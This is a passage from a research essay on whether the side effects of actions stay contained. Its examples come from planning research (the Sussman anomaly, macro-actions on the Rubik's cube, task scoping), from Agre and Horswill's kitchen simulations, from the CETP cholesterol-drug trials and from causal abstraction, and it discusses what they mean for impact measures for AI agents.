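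If distant parts of the world shared only a few summary variables, an agent could check those and ignore the rest. In *Computing Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth tested this on a small linear model. About three variables from one neighborhood seemed to contain everything relevant to either of two others, and two of the three were nearly identical in both cases. But Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, note that the Telephone Theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. It applies equally to a chain that preserves everything. Wentworth has conceded that his claim about this was too strong. The overview also cites his report that attempts to compute such summaries basically failed for the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, though a test on an image-generating network went well. Experiments are therefore still needed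 to find out how small the summaries are, and few have been done.

### When small changes grow

Even a very small summary wouldn't show that side effects are contained, because information about an action can disappear while its effects spread. Suppose a player's aim on a frictionless billiard table is off by a thousandth of a degree, and the balls lie about ten ball-widths apart. The error in direction grows roughly tenfold at each collision, so the fourth ball in the chain is off by about a degree, and soon every ball is somewhere it wouldn't otherwise have been. Yet nobody could work out the original error by looking at the table, and only the total energy is still easy to predict. An impact measure that compared forecasts would miss the error, but one that compared the balls' actual positions would detect a change in all of them.

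Simon's walls work because differences in heat even out, but in other systems small differences grow. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the example of a cone balanced on its tip, which a single air molecule can topple in any direction. A more practical example is fire. A spark that gets through a crack can make the next room as hot as the first, and the size of the crack has little effect on how hot that room gets.

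Cancer, the forum answer's other example of containment, also grows. The immune system has to suppress it continually because weak links between cells don't stop it, and people whose immune systems fail lose that protection.

### A breakfast cook that doesn't plan

Deciding what to do is easier when the problem splits into parts that can be solved separately. Simon illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who guesses blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs only about five hundred.

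Much planning research, including Gerald Sussman's work on stacking blocks, has dealt with steps that interfere with each other. In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), Philip Agre and Ian Horswill asked instead why the steps of everyday tasks interfere so little. They use "lifeworld" to mean an environment described by how people customarily use it. The same kitchen is a different lifeworld for a chef and for a mechanic.

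Their program Toast simulates a short-order cook. In one run it had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, lay the table and clean up. It put butter in a pan, started the toaster while the butter melted, and began laying the table while it waited for the toast. This looks like skilful planning, but the program has no plan. At every tick of the simulated clock, it does the following:

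1. It chooses a food that is already in progress.
2. It looks up the one action that moves this food to its next state.
3. If the action needs tools, it picks tools of the right type.
4. If the tools are clean, it performs the action. If one isn't, it washes that tool instead.

A table is enough for the second step because foods change in only one direction. An egg goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked and, if left too long, to burnt. The program also doesn't need to keep a record of what it was doing, because it can check which eggs are broken. Later versions keep the eggs in use on the counter and all the others in the refrigerator, so any egg in view is one to work on.

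Agre and Horswill formally define a tool as a part of the environment that has a "ready" state, to which the cook can always return it without changing anything else. Any action that combines the tool with something else must start with the tool ready, so the cook doesn't have to keep track of what each whisk last touched.

They then prove that a method which works in a kitchen with self-cleaning tools will also work with ordinary tools, if the cook cleans each tool before using it. Cleaning affects only the tool, so the eggs stay as they were and the cook can carry on with the method. Another proof covers cooking several things at once. If two methods change entirely different objects, the cook can switch between them in any pattern, and both will succeed as long as the cook keeps returning to each.

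The second proof assumes that the cook can leave one task alone while doing another. To show what can go wrong without this assumption, Agre and Horswill describe two switches that always flip together. If one is on and the other is off, no amount of flipping will turn both on. They admit that being able to do nothing is "not a trivial assumption". An egg left in a hot pan, for example, keeps cooking.

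More importantly, the simulation lets an action change only the objects it involves. A hot pan can't melt the butter next to it, and dirty washing-up water doesn't go anywhere. Toast therefore shows how easy planning would be if side effects were contained, but it can't be evidence that they are contained in the real world, because its designers built the containment in.

The tools provide some support for goal-independence. The same clean whisk can be used for an omelette today and a sauce tomorrow, and washing it is the same subtask in both cases. But the formal results also allow a cook who never washes anything and always takes a fresh fork, which Agre and Horswill note works as long as the supply of forks is infinite. This cook makes the same breakfast as one who washes up, but leaves the kitchen unusable.

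### Shelves, shifts and spare burners

Real kitchens lack such guarantees, so Agre and Horswill list what keeps tasks apart in practice. Most obviously, cooks prepare different recipes on different stretches of counter, and what happens at one end seldom matters at the other. Agre and Horswill add that distance doesn't guarantee separation, since a cook who uses up the flour at one end leaves none for the other. Tasks that use different materials or happen at different times also have fewer ways to interfere with each other, and dividing roles gives each person a separate area to look after.

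Most tools help keep tasks apart because they don't stay committed to one job. A screwdriver is free again as soon as the screw is in. Bowls are an exception, because batter may have to sit in one while the cook does something else. So are stove burners, which have to stay with a dish until it is done, and clamps, which have to stay on until the glue is dry. Two tasks that need such tools can easily end up waiting for each other, and Agre and Horswill say this happens when people cook for more guests than the kitchen can handle. Most of the time, however, people own enough bowls that they don't work out a schedule.

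Films of real cooking support this. De Léon (2003), in *Actions, Artefacts and Cognition*, filmed ten people making a meal in their own kitchens. One of them, Marcus, had potatoes on a good hot plate and peas on a bad one. When he wanted the good one for the peas, he took the potatoes off and left them in their hot water to keep warm. Robert's spices began to smoke before he had finished chopping the onion, so he chopped faster. Belinda looked at her watch and estimated that her rice needed another 15 minutes, but she didn't use the watch for it again. She looked at the rice, tasted it, added water, and turned it off about 22 minutes after the estimate.

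The parts of these meals were clearly not independent, but the cooks had enough slack to handle the collisions. That slack can mean slightly overcooked potatoes or a cupboard full of bowls that people seldom use. De Léon remarks that home cooks usually don't need to be as efficient as possible, though a large dinner party may be different. Films of ten home cooks can't show how often collisions become unmanageable in a busy restaurant, but they do suggest that an agent that tries to use every burner all the time will lose some of the slack that keeps its tasks apart.

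### Who keeps the tasks apart?

Upkeep is the item on Agre and Horswill's list that matters most for a natural impact measure. People restock the pantry and put things back where they belong, usually without any particular meal in mind. Agre and Horswill call some of these habits "stabilization," a term from a 1995 paper by Hammond, Converse and Grass. The habits keep the relationship between people and their things steady, so that the hammer or the open box of cornflakes is where they expect it. Somebody who always keeps a working flashlight in the car doesn't have to plan before each trip for a breakdown at night.

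Hospitals do this on a larger scale. Staff can't see whether a surface is sterile, so they wash their hands, wrap clean instruments in paper and disinfect every room at regular intervals rather than waiting for signs of contamination. According to Agre and Horswill, they would keep doing this even if the hospital temporarily had no patients.

This is better evidence for goal-independent subtasks than anything in the restaurant argument, because people do the work without knowing which goal it will serve. It is also evidence that keeping tasks separate takes effort. A pantry stays in order only because somebody tidies it, and if everyone stopped, tasks that used to be separate would begin to interfere within days. Even the walls in Simon's example had to be built. A hydrogen bond, by contrast, is weaker than a covalent bond without anyone maintaining the difference.

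This difference affects who is protected. Weak physical links slow the spread of heat regardless of whom it would bother, but people maintain the separations that are useful to them. Agre and Horswill observe that cats and people live in the same house but in different lifeworlds, with different uses for upholstery and balls of yarn. An impact measure based on maintained boundaries would favour the people who maintain them, just as the cooks set their limits without regard for the cockroaches.

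It would also have to deal with an agent that uses the order without helping to maintain it. Such an agent could take the hammer from its usual place, finish the job quickly and leave the hammer on the roof. The agent would have moved only one object, but the next person who needed the hammer would have to look for it.

Agre and Horswill acknowledge that their analysis assumes people use objects in customary ways, and that people improvise when the usual ways fail. Their examples include straightening a car's bumper by driving it into a concrete wall and prying open a lid with a spoon handle. An agent that searches widely for solutions will probably find more such uses than a cook who follows habit. The proof about tools doesn't cover these uses, because a spoon that gets bent won't be ready to use again after washing.

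## Stacked blocks and the Rubik's cube: what planning research found

The best-known example of interfering steps in planning research needs only three blocks.

### Three blocks on a table

Blocks A and B stand on a table, and C stands on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot arm can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is standing on it. Researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in the 1970s.

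The goal has two parts, so a simple planner works on one and then the other. If it starts with "A on B", the arm moves C to the table to free A, then puts A on B. B now has to go on C, but the arm can't lift B without first taking A off, which undoes the first subgoal.

Starting with "B on C" works no better. B and C are both free, so the arm can put B on C in one move. But A is then beneath C and B, so the arm has to take B off C again to reach it.

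The shortest solution moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first move frees A so that it can later go on B, the second completes the other subgoal, and the third puts A on B. Each part of the goal is easy, but a planner that takes the quickest way to either part without considering the other has to undo its own work.

Subgoals are *serializable* if a planner can reach them in some order without undoing those it has already reached. Allen, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects*, credit Richard Korf with exploring this condition in 1985. In the blocks problem, "B on C" and then "A on B" is the right order, but it works only if the planner moves C off A before putting B on C. If the planner adds "C on the table" as a first subgoal, the order works from every starting arrangement. The stated goal doesn't mention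 the table, so dividing the problem well requires some knowledge of towers.

A subtask can also serve many goals and still spoil other subtasks. *On Policy Reuse* (Bonet, Drexler and Geffner, 2024) describes a general rule for putting any block on any other, which is to clear both blocks, then stack them. Another program can build towers by calling this rule repeatedly, but it has to choose the blocks in the right order. Suppose a program uses the rule to put B on C, then A on B, and repeats this until both are in place. If it always clears blocks onto the table, it will take seven moves to solve Sussman's problem instead of three, because clearing a block can mean undoing a stack it has just built.

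### Rough plans and their gaps

Planners can cope with longer tasks by working in layers. In one kind of hierarchical planning, people supply recipes that divide each task into subtasks, so that "deliver the parcel" becomes loading, driving and unloading. In another kind, the planner makes a rough plan that ignores some details, then fills them in. *Macro-FF* (Botea, Enzenberger and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of driving a truck between two places, which in a detailed model involves fuelling the truck, assigning a driver and driving. A rough plan could include only the drives, and the planner would add the fuel and drivers later.

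This can save a lot of work. Suppose a delivery takes twelve steps and the planner has ten options at each step, which makes a trillion possible sequences. If a rough plan leaves four gaps of three steps each, and the planner can fill each gap separately, it has to check at most 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 short sequences, besides finding the rough plan. A delivery twice as long would leave eight gaps and require at most 8,000 checks. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves that, under certain assumptions, a hierarchy can reduce search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

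One of those assumptions is that filling one gap doesn't affect the others. If the truck has a single tank of fuel, a detour in the second gap may leave too little for the third, and the planner has to fill both gaps together. In the example, the number of checks rises as follows:

| Gaps that affect each other | Sequences to check |
|---|---|
| None | 4,000 |
| Two | 1,002,000 |
| Three | 1,000,001,000 |
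| All four | 1,000,000,000,000 |

Bacchus and Yang give the general formula in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. With *b* options at each step, filling *r* linked gaps of *k* steps each takes on the order of *b*<sup>*rk*</sup> checks. The size of the largest linked group therefore matters much more than the number of gaps. If a single gap takes 1,000 checks, a hundred gaps linked only in pairs would take 50 million, while ten gaps all linked together would take 10<sup>30</sup>.

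These numbers support tailcalled's argument from search, but they are also consistent with the argument's limit, that search protects only what the plan still needs. Fuel links two gaps because the truck needs it for the later one. Exhaust doesn't link any gaps, so the planner can fill each one separately and save the same amount of work no matter how many people breathe the fumes.

A rough plan can also turn out to be impossible. If it sends the truck across a desert with no fuel station, no way of filling in the details will make it work, and the planner has to go back and find another. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) gives the condition under which this never happens. Whenever the problem has a detailed solution, every rough plan can be filled in to produce one. In their longer report, Bacchus and Yang call this a strong requirement that planners often don't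 meet in practice. In their experiments, hierarchies made search more efficient only when most rough plans could be filled in, and sometimes made it less efficient when they couldn't.

To estimate the effect of failed refinements, Bacchus and Yang treat refinement as a matter of chance. Each rough plan has several possible refinements at the next level of detail, and each of those can be refined further with probability *p*. If there are always three possible refinements and *p* = 0.9, a plan that passes the first check has about a 0.1% chance of running out of workable refinements within five levels. With *p* = 0.3, the chance is about 75%. A related analysis, *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, predicts a sharp boundary beyond which hierarchies give no benefit.

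A poorly chosen hierarchy can worsen the solutions as well as the search. In *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, Bäckström and Jonsson recall that a method for building hierarchies automatically had produced exponential speed-ups in some cases. They had shown in 1995 that the same method could also produce solutions exponentially longer than the best ones. In their view, few methods, if any, come with a guarantee, and each application needs careful analysis to determine whether a hierarchy will help. These results fit better with practical problems having some good divisions and many bad ones that look similar at the abstract level than with the right divisions generally being obvious.

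### A lock with linked dials

Allen and colleagues studied black-box planning, in which the planner has much less information. It has no access to the rules of its world and can only try actions in a simulator and look at the resulting state, which is a list of variables such as the positions of the tiles in a puzzle. The simplest guide is to count the variables that still differ from the goal and explore the states with the lowest count first. This treats every variable as a separate subgoal, so it can be a very poor guide when fixing one variable spoils several others.

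To measure how badly, they define the *effect size* of an action as the largest number of variables it can change in any state where the action is possible. A *macro-action* is a fixed sequence of basic actions that the planner treats as a single step. Its effect size counts only the variables that differ between the beginning and end of the sequence, so a variable that changes and then returns to its old value doesn't count. This is very close to the crude impact measure for the house move, which also compared only the beginning and end of the day.

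Their first test was a suitcase lock. Simon's safe was easy to open because the thief could solve each dial separately, but on this lock one action can turn several dials at once. A small version shows the problem. Suppose a lock has four dials that each show 0 or 1, and it opens at 0000. It also has four buttons, and each button flips every dial except the one with its own number. The lock now shows 1000, so only one dial is wrong. No single press will fix it, and the shortest solution is this:

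| Press | Dials | Dials still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1000 | 1 |
| Button 2 | 0011 | 2 |
| Button 3 | 1110 | 3 |
| Button 4 | 0000 | 0 |

The number of wrong dials rises until the last press. A planner that relied on this count would rank the start, which is three presses from the solution, above the state with three wrong dials, which is one press away.

Allen and colleagues generated such locks at random and compared the count with the true distance to the goal. For ten dials with two digits each, the correlation was 1.000 when each action changed one dial. It fell to 0.200 when actions changed two dials on average, to 0.110 with three, and to zero with six. For five dials with four digits, it fell from 0.775 to 0.263, 0.046 and 0.000. (It starts below 1 because a wrong dial may need one turn or two, and the count doesn't distinguish them.)

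The number of states the planner had to generate also grew roughly exponentially. On a ten-dial lock with two digits per dial, the planner generates at most 100 states if each action changes one dial, but may generate as many as 10,240 if each action changes nine.

However, the links in these locks run at random between all the dials, so the dials don't form groups like Simon's rooms. If the dials were linked only in fixed pairs, the lock would split into five small problems, and a planner that knew the pairs could solve them one at a time.

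### Sequences that put nearly everything back

The three button presses in the example form a macro-action with an effect size of 1. They disturb every dial along the way, but only the first dial ends up changed. A planner that had such a sequence for each dial could rely on the count again. Allen and colleagues therefore wrote a program that searches for sequences with small net effects.

The program starts from a random state and, without being given a goal, tries out sequences of actions in the simulator. It scores each sequence by adding its length to the number of variables it has changed, and extends the sequences with the lowest scores first. It discards duplicates and sequences that change nothing. At the end it keeps the sequences that changed the fewest variables.

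The hardest test was the Rubik's cube, which was also the example in tailcalled's post. The cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> states, and each basic move changes 20 of the simulator's 48 variables. The program spent a million simulator steps finding 576 sequences. The planner then tried to solve 100 scrambled cubes with different sets of moves:

| Moves available | States generated | Cubes solved | Variables still wrong |
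|---|---|---|---|
| Basic moves only | Over 2 million | 0% | 11.8 |
| Basic moves and random sequences | Over 2 million | 0% | 16.4 |
| Basic moves and learned sequences | 171,331 | 100% | 0 |
| Basic moves and human experts' sequences | 30,229 | 100% | 0 |

There were as many random sequences as learned ones, and they were just as long, so longer steps alone don't explain the success. The learned sequences probably worked because their net effects were small, though other differences between the two sets could also have contributed.

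The 15-puzzle, a tray of sliding tiles with one blank space, is the opposite case. A basic move changes only the blank and one tile, but a carelessly chosen sequence changes many more tiles. The learned sequences cut the average search from 30,841 states to 4,952, while random ones raised it to 72,542. Many of the learned sequences made sense to people. One exchanged three tiles and left the blank in place. Another, for the cube, swapped three pairs of pieces while keeping each pair together.

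Learned sequences helped in nearly all the other problems too. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the planner moves a stack of disks between pegs, the share of problems solved rose from 78% to 100%. The exception was Depot, which combines deliveries with stacked crates. The share solved there fell from 74% to 60%, although a planner with access to the full rules solved every problem. Each added sequence gives the planner another option to evaluate at every step, so a sequence that seldom helps can make the planner perform worse.

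### Do the same sequences serve other goals?

Allen and colleagues then gave the planner 100 random goals for each puzzle and let it reuse the old sequences. It solved every problem with slightly less search than before, averaging 4,780 states for the 15-puzzle and 152,504 for the cube.

This is the clearest result so far in favour of goal-independence. A program found subtasks with small net effects without being given any goal, and they turned out to be useful for a hundred different goals. However, the goals were very similar in kind, since each specified a complete arrangement of the same puzzle. A cube's moves work the same way from every position, so choosing a new target arrangement is much like relabelling the stickers, and the old sequences should be expected to keep working. The 15-puzzle is a slightly better test, because the position of the blank limits which moves are possible.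 In both puzzles, the goals differed from each other less than the copper thief's goal differed from the family's.

The size of an effect also depends on how we describe the puzzle. Swapping three corners of a cube changes nine stickers but only three pieces. This hardly matters for planning, as long as the description helps the planner find solutions. But it creates the same problem for an impact measure as in Thorstad's Dreamland, where the result depended on how finely the modeller divided up the states.

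### The price in moves

The planner's solutions averaged 378 basic moves with learned sequences and 319 with the experts' sequences. Human speed-solvers typically need about 60, and no position requires more than 26 quarter turns.

The extra moves are needed to put pieces back. A sequence whose net effect is to change only three pieces has to disturb many others along the way and then restore them, even if they were in the wrong place to begin with. Human solvers also preserve the parts they have already solved, but they don't have to preserve the rest. Allen and colleagues suggest adding sequences that are allowed to disturb unsolved variables, followed by others that solve those variables.

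That would be a sensible improvement for a puzzle, but it is a problem for natural impact regularization, because the efficient method protects only what the solver has finished and still needs. If the unsolved pieces belonged to somebody else, a fast solver would still scramble them. The contained method takes about six times as many moves, so an agent trying to save time would have a reason to abandon it.

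Even the contained sequences undo their side effects only once they are finished. Someone who stops halfway through a learned sequence may leave the cube more scrambled than before, just as Simon's first watchmaker loses his work when the telephone rings. In the house move, if a family carried all the neighbours' furniture into the street and returned it by evening, the net effect would be zero, but the neighbours might still object to being without it during the day and to the risk of rain.

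### Leaving out what the goal doesn't need

Planners can also divide a problem by ignoring most of the world. *Task Scoping*, by Fishman, Kumar and colleagues, considers an agent in the video game Minecraft whose model covers everything it might have to do, including building, cooking and fighting. Most of that model is irrelevant to making a bed, but its size can make planning impossible.

Task scoping removes the irrelevant parts of a problem before planning begins. It works backwards from the goal, keeping the variables in the goal, the actions that change them, the conditions those actions require, and so on. It can also drop a condition that holds at the start if no relevant action could change it. In one example, the agent has to make an axe and not be hungry at the end. It isn't hungry at the start, and neither collecting sticks and stone nor making the axe affects hunger, so the method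 discards hunting, gathering, eating and waiting.

Fishman and colleagues prove that scoping never removes an action from any of the shortest optimal plans. In Minecraft, it made one planner 75 times as fast, even counting the time spent on scoping. So the plan clearly splits into separate parts.

But the split depends on the goal and the starting state. If the agent were hungry at the start, eating would become relevant to the same task. So a planner can't work out the split in advance and reuse it for every problem, as it can with the cube sequences.

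The method also removes side effects from the planner's model. In the same example, hunting leaves the agent hungry, while gathering doesn't change its hunger. If the task is only to collect food, the scoping procedure treats the two as interchangeable, because they have the same effect on the amount of food and nothing else is relevant. This is correct for the task as stated, but an efficient planner may no longer have a variable for the thing it damages, so an impact measure would have to use the larger model that the planner discarded.

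### How people divide up a tower

Puzzles usually let people take back a move. *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs* (Binder, Mattar and colleagues, 2025) studied a building task that didn't. People had to fill the on-screen outline of a tower exactly with rectangular blocks, which they couldn't move once placed. A subgoal was a rectangular region of the outline. Filling one region perfectly could still leave a gap elsewhere that no block would fit.

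The researchers first simulated different ways of choosing subgoals for 500 towers. A short-sighted strategy chose the next region based only on how much of the tower it would complete and how hard it would be to plan. This strategy reached a dead end on 68% of the towers. Looking one subgoal further ahead reduced this to 17%, but required evaluating about 1,141 possible subgoals on average instead of 111. Giving more weight to easy subgoals generally made dead ends more common.

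Dividing the task still helped a great deal. Without subgoals, a standard search considered about 110,000 states on average for the largest third of the towers. On the towers that all the strategies could solve, the strategies that used subgoals considered 9 to 14 states in total, not counting the work of choosing the subgoals.

People seem to be reasonably good at choosing between regions. When about 80 participants saw two regions of equal size, they picked the easier one 73% of the time, and they took less time to choose than others had needed to plan even one such region. In a further experiment with two groups of 100, the regions were about equally hard but led to different amounts of later work. Models that accounted for the later work predicted people's choices better than the model that ignored it, though they left much of the variation unexplained. In the two groups, 57% and 46%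 of participants said they usually or always considered later work, and about a quarter said they rarely or never did.

Byrnes's account of thinking fits these results better than the picture of separate problem-solvers. Many participants apparently kept the rest of the tower in mind while choosing a part. The simulated dead ends also show that success on a subtask is weak evidence that the whole plan will work. The regions were complete and the blocks stayed inside them, but the choice of region had already made the tower impossible to finish.

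### When effects have effects

In standard planning models, the modeller specifies what each action changes, and everything else stays the same. Allen's planner couldn't read such a specification, but the simulator still computed every change, and only its variables could change. The modeller also decides what to leave out. In Botea's truck example, if the model has no action for fuelling, trucks in that world don't need fuel. Side effects stay contained in these worlds, as in the kitchen in Agre and Horswill's simulation, because the designers built them that way.

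*Termination Properties of Transition Rules for Indirect Effects* (Elahi, Fadnis and Rintanen, 2024) examines actions that can set off further changes. Its models include rules that fire automatically whenever their conditions hold. After each action, the rules keep firing until none applies, and only then can the agent act again.

One such rule can spoil the lock sequence from earlier. Suppose a spring inside the lock sets dial 3 back to 0 whenever dials 1, 2 and 3 all show 1. Starting from 1000, the first two presses lead to 1110 as before. The spring then turns this into 1100, and the last press gives 0010 instead of 0000, so the sequence fixes dial 1 but also changes dial 3. Starting from 0000, the same three presses never trigger the spring and change only dial 1.

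A program that tested the sequence only from 0000 would therefore record an effect size of 1, when the correct value is at least 2. Allen and colleagues measured each sequence from only one state because they could not test every state. This shortcut was reasonable for their puzzles, but it is risky when hidden rules depend on circumstances.

With more rules, an action may not have a single effect to measure. If a cook drops a piece of chicken near two dogs, whichever dog arrives first will eat it, so the action has two possible outcomes. The rules may also never stop, as when one rule switches a light on whenever it is off and another switches it off whenever it is on. Elahi and colleagues prove that checking for either problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Deciding whether a plan exists at all is also PSPACE-complete, which makes checking for these problems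 about as hard as planning itself in the worst case.

Even rules that are certain to stop can run for a very long time. In one example, the rules come in pairs, and each rule that fires switches itself off and switches on both rules in the next pair. A single action can set off 2,046 firings with ten pairs and more than two million with twenty.

In easier cases, the rules that an action can trigger branch out like a tree, and rules on different branches don't interfere with each other. The final state is then always the same, and a program can verify this quickly. Elahi and colleagues used such rules in a delivery problem, for example by making trucks unload every package that had reached its destination. This made several planners much faster on large problems. But the quick test checks that the branches are separate, so it can confirm containment only where the rules already ensure it.

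The second experiment used the Game of Life, in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. The agent could control only the cells in the leftmost column and had to bring a cell in the rightmost column to life. On a seven-by-seven grid, it set cells during the first three steps and then waited, and the pattern reached the rightmost column at the ninth step. The rules allow only one next state, so the final state was certain, but counting only the cells the agent had set directly would have missed nearly everything that happened on the grid.

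This agent could at least foresee the result, because the researchers had written down every rule and the grid had an edge. It also had to wait for each round of rules to finish before it acted again. Outside such a model, people usually act while the effects of their last action are still spreading, and some of the rules are still undiscovered.

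## A drug that raised "good" cholesterol: when naming a step does not fix its effects

Drug developers act on the human body without knowing all its rules. In one of their plans, the final goal was to reduce heart attacks and the subgoal was to raise HDL cholesterol. Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles of fat and protein. LDL particles can leave cholesterol in artery walls, so doctors call LDL cholesterol "bad". They call HDL cholesterol "good" because people with more of it tend to have fewer heart attacks.

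A blood protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into LDL and similar particles. In 1990, researchers in Japan described people with no measurable CETP, who had much more HDL than usual and somewhat less LDL. Armitage, Holmes and Preiss (2019), in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*, trace interest in drugs that block CETP to this discovery. The plan seemed to split neatly into two steps, in which chemists would look for a molecule that raised HDL and the higher HDL would then help prevent cardiovascular disease.

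### What torcetrapib did

The ILLUMINATE trial tested the first of these drugs, torcetrapib, on 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. Everyone took atorvastatin, a common drug that lowers LDL. Half, chosen at random, also took torcetrapib, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking it.

After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. The drug had achieved its subgoal, but 93 people in that group died, compared with 59 in the other. Major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, affected 6.2% of the torcetrapib group and 5.0% of the other group. Allowing for time in the trial, their rate was 25% higher with torcetrapib, and the death rate was 58% higher. According to *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, the original plan was to follow patients for about four and a half years.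 The organisers stopped the trial in December 2006, when half the patients had been in it for less than 550 days.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, by 5.4 mm Hg on average. Patients taking it had more sodium and less potassium in their blood, and more aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt. Rader argued in an editorial on the trial that these changes probably contributed to the deaths, because aldosterone raises blood pressure and damages blood vessels directly. Cardiovascular deaths were more common among patients whose blood salts had changed most.

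Blood pressure alone doesn't explain the harm. Patients with larger rises in systolic pressure died less often than those with smaller rises, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), which also reports that nobody has established the cause. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because patients who respond differently to a drug may also differ in other ways.

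There is better evidence that the rise in blood pressure had nothing to do with CETP. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a review of the failed attempts to use HDL, notes that torcetrapib also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP. The drug must therefore have had an effect other than the one its developers chose it for.

The same review argues against this explanation of the trial's result. It adds three figures: a 25% increase in deaths (actually the increase in cardiovascular events), the 25% reduction expected from lower LDL, and the 75% reduction expected from higher HDL. The unwanted effect would therefore have had to raise mortality by about 125%, which the review describes as very unlikely. But without the assumption that raising HDL prevents deaths, the total is only 50%. The review's stronger argument is that a later drug, dalcetrapib, did not raise blood pressure but still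 failed to reduce cardiovascular deaths.

### What the later drugs did

If the harm came from the molecule itself, other molecules could still block CETP safely. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* drew that conclusion while trials of dalcetrapib and anacetrapib were under way. The figures below for the first four drugs come from Armitage and colleagues. Those for obicetrapib come from a poster by the drug's developer, *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nicholls, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), which combines two year-long trials.

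| Drug | People | HDL | LDL | Rate of major cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 25% higher |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | about +25% | no change | 4% higher, within chance |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +132% | −37% | 1% higher, within chance |
| Anacetrapib | about 30,000 | doubled | lower | 9% lower |
| Obicetrapib | 2,884 | +140% | −38% | 23% lower, within chance |

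The trials counted slightly different events and lasted for different periods, so small differences between rows mean little. Dalcetrapib comes closest to testing the subgoal of raising HDL on its own, because it left LDL unchanged and raised systolic pressure by only 0.6 mm Hg. After a median of 31 months, it had not detectably reduced events. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL but did not detectably reduce events either.

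Anacetrapib did reduce cardiovascular events over four years, but genetic studies suggest that the rise in HDL may not be the reason. A study of more than 150,000 people in China found no clear link between cardiovascular events and variants of the CETP gene that raise HDL without lowering LDL. Armitage and colleagues report that, in the genetic evidence as a whole, the benefit of a CETP variant matches its effect on the particles that carry "bad" cholesterol. Variants that don't affect those particles don't change the risk.

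Developers have since kept the step but changed its purpose. They now present obicetrapib, the latest drug of this kind, as a way to lower LDL. *Safety and Efficacy of Obicetrapib in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (Nicholls, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that average blood pressure hardly changed in the larger of the drug's two trials. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) recommends the drug for its effect on LDL and does not mention HDL, though it lists hypertension among the most common side effects. Menarini (2026), which applied for the licence, announced the European Commission's approval in September. A trial of more than 9,000 people is still testing whether obicetrapib prevents heart attacks, and the developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), expects an interim result in early 2027.

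So blocking CETP turned out to be a subtask that could serve more than one subgoal. Showing that a particular molecule did this without torcetrapib's harm took a separate trial. Before the main anacetrapib trial, researchers gave the drug or a placebo to 1,623 people for 18 months to rule out a 25% increase in cardiovascular events like the one seen with torcetrapib. They found no such increase, but later work showed that anacetrapib builds up in body fat, and nobody is seeking approval for it.

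### Two ways to raise a total

*Structural causal models* offer a precise way to describe what went wrong. Such a model is a list of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from its direct causes and some background conditions. An *intervention* replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

A low barometer needle helps forecast rain because air pressure both moves the needle and affects the weather. But holding the needle down with a finger changes only what sets its position, so it doesn't make rain more likely. The hope behind torcetrapib was that HDL influenced heart attacks, but the results so far fit better with HDL being a sign of risk, somewhat like the needle.

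Even when a variable has real influence, an intervention on it can be ambiguous. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines showed this in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004) with total cholesterol, which is roughly the sum of LDL and HDL. Like most doctors at the time, they took LDL to cause heart disease and HDL to prevent it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people who each have an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 will have 100 heart attacks over some period. Each extra point of LDL adds one heart attack, and each extra point of HDL prevents two:

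heart attacks = 100 + (LDL − 130) − 2 × (HDL − 50)

There are many ways to raise the total from 180 to 200:

| Intervention | LDL | HDL | Total | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 50 | 180 | 100 |
| Raise only LDL | 150 | 50 | 200 | 120 |
| Raise only HDL | 130 | 70 | 200 | 60 |
| Raise both equally | 140 | 60 | 200 | 90 |

The question "What happens if we raise total cholesterol by 20 points?" therefore has no single answer. A survey wouldn't reveal this problem, because if LDL varies much more than HDL in the population, people with higher total cholesterol will have more heart attacks, and the total will look like a cause.

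Replacing an instruction about total cholesterol with separate ones for HDL and LDL may only recreate the problem within each instruction. Three CETP drugs all raise HDL, but one also raises aldosterone, another also lowers LDL, and a third does neither.

### Intervene first or summarise first

A coarse causal model is a sound *causal abstraction* of a detailed one if it predicts the results of interventions as well as the detailed model does. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues turned this into a test in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). One can intervene in the detailed model, let it run and summarise the result. Or one can summarise the intervention first and carry it out in the coarse model. The two routes must lead to the same place:

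summary of (detailed model after the intervention) = coarse model after (summary of the intervention)

The equation must hold for every intervention the modeller lists. Where chance plays a part, both sides must give the same probabilities.

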